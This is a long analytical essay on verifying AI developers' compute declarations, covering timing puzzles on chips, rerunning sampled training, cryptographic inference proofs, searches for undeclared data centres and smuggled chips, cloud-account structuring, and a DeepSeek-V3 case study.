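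Confidential computing offers a stronger kind of on-chip record. The chip runs software in a protected environment and signs a statement identifying that software, which an auditor can compare with the declaration. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting organised by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that this requires trust in the manufacturer and its handling of the signing keys. Protection against physical attacks is usually limited, and existing systems were generally unsuitable for large-scale work with frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

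Monfared and colleagues investigated what an outsider could learn without trusting either the chip or the server. Their auditor sends the chip a puzzle that contains fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A chip that is busy with other work should answer more slowly. They designed four kinds of probe:

- A search puzzle asks for an input whose hash falls below a target. The chip has to try many inputs, which occupies its processors and memory.
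- A delay puzzle consists of steps that must happen in order, so adding more processors does not shorten it.
- A matrix puzzle uses the specialised units that do most of the work in AI models. The auditor can check the result with far less computation than it took to produce.
- A memory test measures how quickly the chip can hash stored data. Data kept elsewhere takes longer to reach, so a slow answer suggests that it was not in the chip's own memory.

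The auditor repeats the puzzles at intervals and compares the average time with a limit. Monfared and colleagues found in experiments that changes in solving time and memory delays revealed patterns of use, including when the puzzles shared a chip with other work. They call the results heuristic indicators rather than proof, and do not claim that the method resists every attack.

Matrix puzzles might be most useful in a compute audit for testing chips that the developer reports as idle. The invented developer reports 12 million idle chip-hours, and puzzles sent to those chips at random times could show whether they were free. A prompt answer would be weaker evidence that a chip was idle than a slow answer would be that it was busy, since another chip of the same type might have supplied the prompt answer. The auditor could make this substitution harder by challenging all the supposedly idle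 chips at once. Broken chips would not answer, so the auditor would still need repair records for them.

Running the puzzles on every working chip would take a lot of compute. If they occupied 1% of the invented developer's available compute, they would use 2 million chip-hours, almost half the unexplained remainder. The search puzzles also considerably increase power use and heat, but matrix puzzles do the same job more efficiently.

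### Repeating sampled work

Repeating a job is the most direct test of what the developer says it did. For inference, the auditor runs a recorded request through the declared model on a trusted machine and checks whether the answer matches the recorded one. For training, the auditor starts from a saved copy of the model, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer invented the job or used a different model, the results should differ.

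Repeated computations can differ from the original results even when the developer is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order may change the result slightly. A tiny change can alter the model's next word or, in a mixture-of-experts model, send a token to another expert. The auditor therefore needs the exact software and settings, including the random numbers used to select the model's words. At the AViD workshop in May, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype for inference that overcomes these problems. The workshop account lists assurance of training, including evidence of how much computation a run used, as future research.

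Suppose the hypothetical developer saved its model often enough to divide the 125-million-chip-hour run into 10,000 segments. An average segment would take 12,500 chip-hours. By the sampling rule from the log, checking 59 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment if 5% are false. Repeating the computation for all 59 would take about 740,000 chip-hours, or 0.6% of the declared run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about a month.

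The auditor can also time the segments, which serves as the speed test for checking the declared chip-hours. A few segments are enough, because a slower or faster program should affect most of them. The trusted cluster might run more efficiently than the original because its chips exchange data with fewer others, so the auditor has to allow for the difference in size.

Repeating the declared computation does not alone show what else the original chips were doing. Every segment could be genuine even if the developer ran another job between them. Kimpson reports that power readings put a much tighter limit on the possible amount of hidden compute when the auditor can rerun the declared work, because the auditor can then measure how much power that work should use.

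Trusted machines are expensive mainly because someone has to build and guard a facility that both sides accept. The developer must believe that its model and data will not leak, and the auditor that the machines give correct results. *A system overview* proposes repeating calculations on different computers isolated from outside networks, so that neither side has to rely on a single supplier's chips.

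### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the auditor check a calculation without repeating it. The developer first publishes a commitment to a model, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer. The auditor checks the proof to see whether the committed model produced that answer. A "zero-knowledge" proof allows this check without revealing the weights.

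In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Its main purpose is to let users detect whether a provider has secretly substituted another model or an attacker has changed the answer in transit. Anthropic adds that the technique could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

Generating a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Checking a proof is much easier. In Anthropic's tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, one H100 generated a proof of about 19 megabytes per request, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*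 (2026).

This is a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier open-source system. VerInf needed about 14.3 hours on a small Nvidia computer to generate a 93.6-gigabyte proof for 1,000 tokens of the same model, and checking the proof took another 17.7 hours. The two tests used different hardware and tasks, so the figures do not measure the progress exactly.

The invented developer still could not prove all of its inference. That inference took 40 million chip-hours, so the proofs would take 2.8 to 3.8 billion, at least 14 times the developer's entire available compute. Proving one answer in 1,000 would take 2.8 to 3.8 million chip-hours, or 7 to 9.5% of the compute used for inference. Repeating the same sample on equally efficient trusted machines would take only 40,000 chip-hours. Proofs may be worth the extra compute when the two sides cannot agree on trusted machines.

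The auditor would have to choose the sample after the developer had committed to the full record, as with the log. Even a proof for every answer would not show what the chips did the rest of the time, so the auditor would still have to compare the proven work with the available chip-hours. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed extending such proofs to the amount of computation used in training, which would be more directly useful for checking the invented developer's largest entry.

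### Should verification start with inference?

The tools for checking inference are more advanced than those for checking training, which led to a disagreement about where to concentrate research. *AI 2040*, a plan for an international agreement on AI, proposes verifying inference first and adding training later. On 1 December, Lui (2026) warned in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into verifying inference.

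Under inference-only verification, auditors would confirm that monitored chips were running permitted models and doing nothing else. They could recompute a sample of the models' answers or check proofs, and use other methods to look for undeclared work. This would suit an agreement to pause all training, because auditors would not have to decide whether a particular training run was allowed. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that develops verification equipment, gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that verification systems could prove.

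A strong practical argument for starting with inference checks is that they might keep data centres open during a pause. David (in Somerville) (2026), a forum author who disclaims expertise, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. A pause agreed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working inference checks would let the machines serve customers again without letting them train new models.

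Companies also have their own reasons to want these checks. Customers may want to know which model answered them, and an AI company may want to detect whether an employee or attacker has tampered with its service. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appeared feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Commercial demand makes it easier to find funding and test sites than for a tool that only treaty inspectors would use.

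Lui argues against relying on inference verification alone. She does not call it useless or propose replacing it with training verification. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. If researchers developed only the inference tools, governments that wanted to limit training rather than pause it completely would have no good way to enforce the limit.

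Lui's caution seems right for a compute audit of a company that is allowed to train models. The invented developer declares 185 million chip-hours of work, including 40 million for inference. A perfect check of inference would leave the other 78% untested, including the training run that causes most of the uncertainty in the balance. Inference is also hard to separate from training, because reinforcement learning generates large amounts of text before training on it. An auditor who confirmed that a permitted model had written the text would still need to know whether it was used for training.

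Tools for overseeing inference are less mature than their commercial use suggests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen had some commercial technology already in production, but none was adequate against a technically advanced state that ran the service itself. The ratings were better when the company cooperated and the person trying to evade the controls was a user with limited means.

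In 2025, the United Nations brief listed the split of compute between training and inference as something auditors could verify then or soon. Kimpson's results support that as a research goal, but they come from one chip and a small model, which is far from the scale of a fleet. An auditor working now would probably learn more by repeating a few segments of the largest training run than by waiting for a monitor that can classify every chip, provided the developer has kept the saved states and the software.

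## Looking for chips and data centres missing from the inventory

An auditor who repeats declared work can learn only about chips in the inventory. Leaving a site out of both available and declared compute does not change the difference between them. Suppose the invented developer runs another 5,000 chips in a building the auditor doesn't know about. Over 90 days they provide 10.8 million chip-hours, enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The unexplained remainder stays at 4.6 million chip-hours, and more precise measurements at the declared sites would not change that.

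To find such a site, the auditor needs evidence from outside the inventory. The sizes below for images and grid connections are rough inferences from power figures and have not been tested as detection limits.

| Evidence | Smallest facility it could plausibly reveal | How a facility could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and shipments | A few chips if records follow each one, but only very large fleets from national totals | Smuggling, resale or a front company |
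| Satellite and thermal images | A purpose-built site drawing tens of megawatts | An ordinary building with ordinary cooling |
| Grid connections | A site that needs a new connection, probably above 10 megawatts | An existing connection or its own generators |
| Construction permits | Any new building or major conversion | Rented space in an existing data centre |
| Government intelligence | No fixed minimum | Nobody talks, and nobody is watching |

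### Chip sales and shipments

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres, partly because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Researchers can estimate the main suppliers' output. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Customs records give a rough idea of where chips go. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

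These totals are too coarse to reveal one missing site. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to its ownership estimates, in which Oracle's Nvidia chips had not been subtracted from a category called "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by 5%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 20 times the invented developer's fleet.

Comparing two records of the same shipments can reveal more. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the largest smuggling case below, that would be about 100,000 chips. The two customs agencies may have classified or dated the same goods differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

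The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, closely resembles a compute audit. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the servers at Megaspeed's sites and found only about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI treats this as weaker evidence than an indictment and allows that none of the chips may have reached China. A discrepancy like this, or one between a manufacturer's invoices and a developer's asset register, is only the start of an investigation.

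### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which created a market for smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method started with the smuggling alleged in indictments and investigative journalism, which added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with about 80,000 chips. Epoch AI then reduced the total for allegations that might be false and increased it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The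 second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

Each of the two results depends on a guess about trade that nobody observed, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about 25% of diverted chips, an estimate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80% for this rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%.

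Other estimates overlap with Epoch AI's but are not independent of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that estimate to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's method. The unit also matters when comparing these figures, because many of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate were faster than an H100. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which fits Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 when both are counted in chips.

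These estimates show that very large numbers of chips can disappear from official records. They are too imprecise to help an auditor decide whether one company has 5,000 undeclared chips, since Epoch AI's interval alone spans about 26 times as many chips as the hypothetical developer's fleet contains.

### Buildings and power

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale AI data centre, because satellite images and monitoring of the power grid would reveal it. Outsiders can also study much smaller sites. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. But estimating the capacity of a known site is easier than finding an unknown one.

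Satellite images can show a building's size, its cooling equipment and its substation. Thermal images add evidence of whether the equipment is running, which could help when a developer describes a site as unfinished. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that cooling equipment might distinguish an AI site from other data centres, but that a state could probably hide the difference. Some H100s need only air cooling, which could also make an AI site harder to identify by its cooling equipment.

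The same paper estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, the power used by 5,500 American homes, and judges this too small to be a useful sign of a secret site. Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per chip, with cooling and other losses added, gives 8 to 12 megawatts. On either estimate, the site would be hard to pick out from the roughly 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, many of which contain no AI chips. Such sites will also become easier to hide, because the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. After two years, the same amount of computing would need about 2.3 megawatts instead of 6.

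Grid applications and construction permits can reveal a site before its chips arrive, and they often name the applicant. They are most useful for new buildings, since a developer that rented space for 5,000 chips in an existing data centre might need neither a new connection nor a permit. A state could also generate its own power. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each of which can supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore considers it feasible, though not easy, for a state to power a secret training run of hundreds of megawatts.

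### Government intelligence

Governments can also track chips secretly. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. Such investigations can produce specific figures. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors alleged that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, which would be about 16,000 chips at the average price in that case.

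An informant or an intercepted message could reveal a site of any size, but nobody can count on having either. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect a state's own satellites and intelligence to show another state's activities in broad outline, such as its investments in computing and power, but not to provide reliable detail about what the chips compute. Intelligence may therefore locate a building that inspectors then have to visit.

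### Work split among cloud accounts

A developer can also keep chips out of the inventory by renting them under several accounts or from several cloud providers. No provider then sees enough of a training run to know that the run has crossed a legal threshold.

A provider can fairly easily detect a training run split among its own data centres, but it cannot see its competitors' machines. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that providers should share information about large customers. Few companies have enough chips for a frontier training run, so only a few would need to share. The exchange would have to protect customers' secrets and comply with competition law.

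They also argue that a well-chosen legal threshold would discourage splitting a run between providers. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every piece below it. This protects only against very large runs, because a developer whose run was slightly above the threshold could evade it with two providers.

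Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn the idea of shared records into a procedure. "Structuring" is a term from finance for breaking a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report. The procedure rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Each provider can record basic measurements of every job, such as its hardware, duration and network traffic.
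- Providers check their customers' identities.
- Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist use the last assumption to set a goal short of making evasion impossible. They consider the method a success if it forces a developer to spend three years or more producing a secret model, because by then other models would have overtaken it.

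The provider first compares each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above any one counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 instead of 10^26, because small jobs can add up to a large one. The provider then adds together each customer's jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is above the limit, someone inspects the customer.

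Seferis and Fist argue that this would catch any run split into consecutive pieces, because splitting changes neither the total nor the speed. Disguising the work should not help, since a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. The method would fail if the pieces could train almost independently, for instance if a developer trained the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and joined them at the end.

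These results come from reasoning, not from tests on cloud data, so the rate of false alarms is unmeasured and could be high. A speed limit that makes a 10^26-operation run take at least three years would be about 10^18 operations per second, which about 1,060 of the invented developer's chips can reach at their peak. Many companies that serve a popular model would exceed it. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because few companies can afford frontier training, but their limit would also affect companies that never train a frontier model.

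The weakest assumption is that the provider identifies its customers correctly. The procedure adds up jobs by customer, so a customer's total leaves out jobs it runs through a front company that the provider takes for a separate customer.

A company audit can use a simpler version. The developer authorises every large compute provider to send the auditor all bills for the developer and its affiliates, much as a bank confirms a client's balance to a financial auditor. There are fewer than ten major providers, so this would take little work, though the auditor should also ask smaller ones. This method does not help with data centres that the developer owns. Heim and colleagues note that an AI company and its in-house compute provider share an interest in false reports, so a regulator may have to inspect those sites directly.

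### Training spread over many small sites

Large training runs normally need thousands of chips on a fast network, so they take place in large buildings. Newer methods reduce the traffic between sites enough for an ordinary internet connection. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then exchange compressed summaries of what changed and average them.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a simulator to estimate what a developer could achieve this way. It assumes that every site stays below 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration threshold anyone has proposed. It also assumes that the sites have internet connections of 100 megabits per second and that the developer can train for up to two years.

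| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost | Compute adjusted for model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 16 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first column already allows for the inefficiency of training at separate sites. The last column also allows for the small memory of each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on far more data than would be ideal. It gives the compute an ordinary data centre would need to produce an equally good model. The paper concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold, which is true of the figures in the first column. In the last column, the figure for the $3.8 billion system is about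 a fifth of 10^26 FLOP. The paper considers this adjustment too harsh for models that are only slightly too small, because developers often choose such models to make inference cheaper.

Individual sites would be very hard to notice. Sixteen H100s draw about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as 21 American homes. The training traffic can stay below 40 megabits per second, less than the 57 that the average American connection can upload.

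The estimates for the largest systems are uncertain, and the result for 10^25 FLOP is more reliable than the one for 10^26. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. The simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the paper extrapolates them to as many as 250 times that number. It also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that all sites finish their work at the same time.

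The paper rates possible countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other non-state groups, and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Yes |
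| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | No |

It also recommends rewarding whistleblowers, since thousands of sites need many staff. Limits on internet speed would be effective against companies but would burden everyone else too much. The memory rule would require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Developers can now fit a larger model at each site by using older chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Closing this gap with the memory rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for the same quality.

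Inspectors who find one site may learn where others are. They should visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because with newer methods a training run can continue after losing some of its sites.

Distributed training therefore defeats rules that rely on finding large buildings, but the chips still exist and someone still has to pay for them. The 10^26 system needs about 75,000 H100s, and a private company would struggle to buy that many unnoticed. The 10^25 system is more worrying for an auditor because its $31 million cost is only about 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

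### Location checks and US rules

A researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the US agency that enforces export controls has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips end up. One remedy is to check roughly where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a software version as feasible and fairly cheap, and suggests combining it with a central register of chips.

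The method suits export controls better than company audits. It could show that a chip is not in an approved country, but could not show whether it is in a declared building or a secret one nearby. Someone who extracted the chip's key could also fake its location. For an audit, the register might be more useful than the distance measurement, because it would show which chips belong to the developer and which have stopped replying.

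The United States had not made location checks mandatory as of 9 December 2026. The Chip Security Act would do so for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism. Either a location signal or periodic inspections would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that a company could move its chips before an expected inspection.

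The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill they released on 8 December, but both chambers of Congress still had to vote. Because the committee's version applies to exports, it would not help an auditor find an American developer's secret site in the United States.

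Rented chips need separate rules because a customer can use them from another country. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet, a practice US rules generally allowed in April 2026. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

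### What can a private auditor do?

A private auditor can search for missing sites mainly by examining the developer's finances and contracts. The developer can provide a list of its subsidiaries, open its payment records, and authorise chip sellers and cloud providers to confirm what they supplied. The auditor can also read public permits and buy commercial satellite images of places that appear in those records.

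Buying or renting the 5,000 undeclared chips would leave a financial trace. At the prices in the distributed training study, 5,000 H100s with their servers and networking would cost about $250 million. Renting them for 90 days at $1.30 to $3.10 an hour would cost $14 to $33 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's average quarterly compute bill in the first half of 2026. A sum that small would not stand out in the total, so the auditor would have to examine individual payments.

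This search fails if someone else pays. A parent company, an investor or a friendly government could buy the chips and let the developer use them, and nothing would appear in the developer's books. A private auditor has no power to demand the buyer's records, open a shipment or enter a building without the owner's consent. A state can do all of these within its borders. Abroad, it would need an agreement that allows inspections or have to rely on intelligence.

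## Working out what an unexplained gap means

If the auditor assumes the invented developer's training run reached 40% MFU, the balance leaves 4.6 million chip-hours unexplained. At 50%, it leaves 29.6 million. The smaller gap equals about 2,100 chips running for 90 days, or the whole fleet running for just under two days. The larger gap equals about 13,700 chips running for 90 days, or the whole fleet running for twelve days.

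A remainder measures how much undeclared work the developer could have done, but it does not show that the developer did any. The developer could have trained a second model in 4.6 million chip-hours, but the remainder would be the same size if there were no other job and the declared training run had been slightly slower than the auditor assumed.

How much a gap should worry the auditor also depends on how common concealment is. Suppose that one developer in a hundred hides a job of 25 million chip-hours and the rest hide nothing. Suppose also that the auditor's best estimate of the MFU is 50%, and that the balance has the standard error of 13.2 million chip-hours from the earlier error budget. A remainder of 29.6 million is then about 12 times as likely to come from a developer that hid such a job as from an honest one. But honest developers outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1, so the chance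 of concealment is still only about 10%, which justifies an investigation but is far too low for an accusation. If the best estimate of the MFU is 40% and the remainder is 4.6 million, the chance is about 0.3%.

### Competing explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Repeated parts of the run are slower than the auditor assumed | They are as fast as the auditor assumed |
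| Broken or idle chips | Repair tickets and low power readings | High power draw at the time |
| Unlogged experiments | Many short jobs with code and owners | One long job on thousands of connected chips |
| An earlier run that continued into the period | Saved copies of that model with dates in the period | The previous audit recorded the run as finished |
| A teacher model | Training data that the teacher generated | The student's data came from elsewhere |
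| Internal use of an unreleased model | Internal access keys and token counts | Too few tokens for the chip-hours |
| Capacity resold to others | A contract, payments and the customer's confirmation | No rental income |
| Another project | A budget and a team that existed before the audit | No manager who approved it |
| Unauthorised use | Unfamiliar accounts, and managers who did not know | Approval from a manager |
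| A concealed training run | Weeks of steady power draw on connected chips, large saved files and missing logs | Another explanation covers the same chips and hours |

The auditor can shorten this list by drawing up a separate balance for each building and each week, which shows where and when the gap arose. If the gap grows while the declared training run is active and disappears when the run stops, the assumed MFU is probably too high. If the gap is confined to, say, 2,100 chips in one building and continues after the run ends, the run's MFU can't be the cause. A developer could still hide a second job on the same chips as the declared run, where it would look like inefficiency, so the auditor should also measure how fast the declared software runs.

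Power and network records can help show what the chips were doing. Chips that drew little power were probably idle or broken. Chips that drew a lot of power but exchanged little data with other servers may have been running small experiments or answering queries. Heavy traffic among thousands of busy chips for several weeks would suggest a large training run, though the developer could have assigned that run to the wrong period. For example, an earlier run on 40,000 chips that ended five days into the audit period would have used 4.8 million chip-hours within the period, slightly more than the smaller remainder.

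A teacher model leaves a gap only if the developer trained or ran it on its own chips and left that work out of the log. So auditors should ask whether a teacher model was used whenever a model seems too good for its declared compute, even if the accounts balance.

Internal use is easy to undercount. Dean and Larsen include in it evaluations, coding agents and the text a model generates during reinforcement learning. The developer may already have counted the compute for generating that text as part of a training job. If two teams each assume the other has logged it, the chip-hours will be missing from both entries. If an AI agent started an experiment, there may be no employee who remembers it, so the auditor has to rely on the log's links between jobs.

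A large gap can have an innocent cause, such as resold capacity. For example, an auditor of SpaceX who overlooked Anthropic's rental of the first Colossus data centre would have found about 300,000 H100-equivalents missing.

Unauthorised use and a concealed training run may leave identical records on the chips. They differ in who approved the work. An employee might be mining cryptocurrency, an intruder might be using stolen credentials, or a small group might be training a model without the chief executive's knowledge. A sincere denial from the chief executive therefore does not rule out a concealed training run.

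The auditor can ask other people. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about a large undeclared job on known chips, including the researchers who worked on it, anyone who altered a legitimate job to hide it, the managers who ordered or coordinated it, and the people who run the cluster. Staff could also confirm an innocent explanation. For example, technicians would remember a month of broken cooling pumps, and the finance department would know about a rental contract.

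### How wrong would the accounts have to be?

Another way to compare the explanations is to work out how large an error each would need to close the gap alone.

| Entry | Figure in the accounts | Needed to explain 4.6 million | Needed to explain 29.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training MFU | 40% or 50%, as assumed | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Inference MFU | 10% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Experiments | 20 million chip-hours | 24.6 million | 49.6 million |
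| Idle time | 12 million chip-hours | 16.6 million | 41.6 million |

Modest errors could explain the smaller remainder, and if two or three occurred together, each could be smaller still. To account for the larger remainder, the developer would need to have left out more than half its experiments or nearly three-quarters of its idle time. The auditor could use power readings to rule out missing idle time. Of the ordinary errors in the table, only a training run slower than the auditor assumed could plausibly explain 29.6 million chip-hours by itself, so the auditor should test the run's speed first.

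### DeepSeek-V3: checking a published figure

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 for outsiders to try part of this work on a real case. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market. It is about as fast as the H100 in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but has slower connections between chips.

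| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 days |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 days |

The figures agree with one another. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying this by 14.8 gives exactly 2,664,000. The pre-training time also fits DeepSeek's statement that this stage took less than two months. But DeepSeek may have calculated some of these numbers from others. If so, they would agree even if the original measurement was wrong.

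Comparing the chip-hours with the model's size is a better test:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing by the pre-training chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, which is an MFU of 35% against the chip's 16-bit peak and 17% against its 8-bit peak. Either comparison is defensible because DeepSeek used a mixture of 8-bit and higher precision. The 35% figure is ordinary for a mixture-of-experts model. Tao and colleagues measured 34 to 40% of the 16-bit peak for such models on newer chips.

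An auditor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would conclude that each chip had run at more than three times its 8-bit peak, and would reject the claim as impossible.

The test detects impossible claims much better than moderately false ones. If pre-training had really taken twice as many chip-hours, the MFU would have been about 17% of the 16-bit peak. That is low, but not far below the average of about 20% that Pedersen and colleagues found across Nvidia's own large clusters. An auditor would need the training logs or a timed test of the original software to rule out twice as many chip-hours.

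*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. But Llama is a dense model with about 11 times as many active parameters as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar number of tokens. The two companies therefore got roughly the same amount of useful work from each chip-hour, so hidden compute isn't needed to explain V3's low total.

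### What DeepSeek's figure leaves out

DeepSeek calculated its training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying the chip-hours of the official training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the cost of developing the model. At the prices in the distributed training study, buying a comparable cluster of 2,048 H100s would cost about $100 million.

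The excluded work could be several times as large as the run. Final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's proportions were similar, its research would have taken 12 to 29 million H800 hours in all, or between eight months and a year and a half on the cluster of 2,048 chips. This is a guess at the scale, based on three other companies.

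DeepSeek also trained V3 on reasoning examples from its R1 series of models. R1 was therefore a teacher model, and the 2.788 million chip-hours do not include its training. V3's post-training used only 5,000 chip-hours, so an auditor would want to know where DeepSeek recorded the compute used to produce R1's examples.

Estimates of DeepSeek's whole fleet were far larger than the cluster. In January 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H800. Over the 57 days of V3's training, a fleet of that size could have provided about 68 million chip-hours, of which the declared run would have used 4%.

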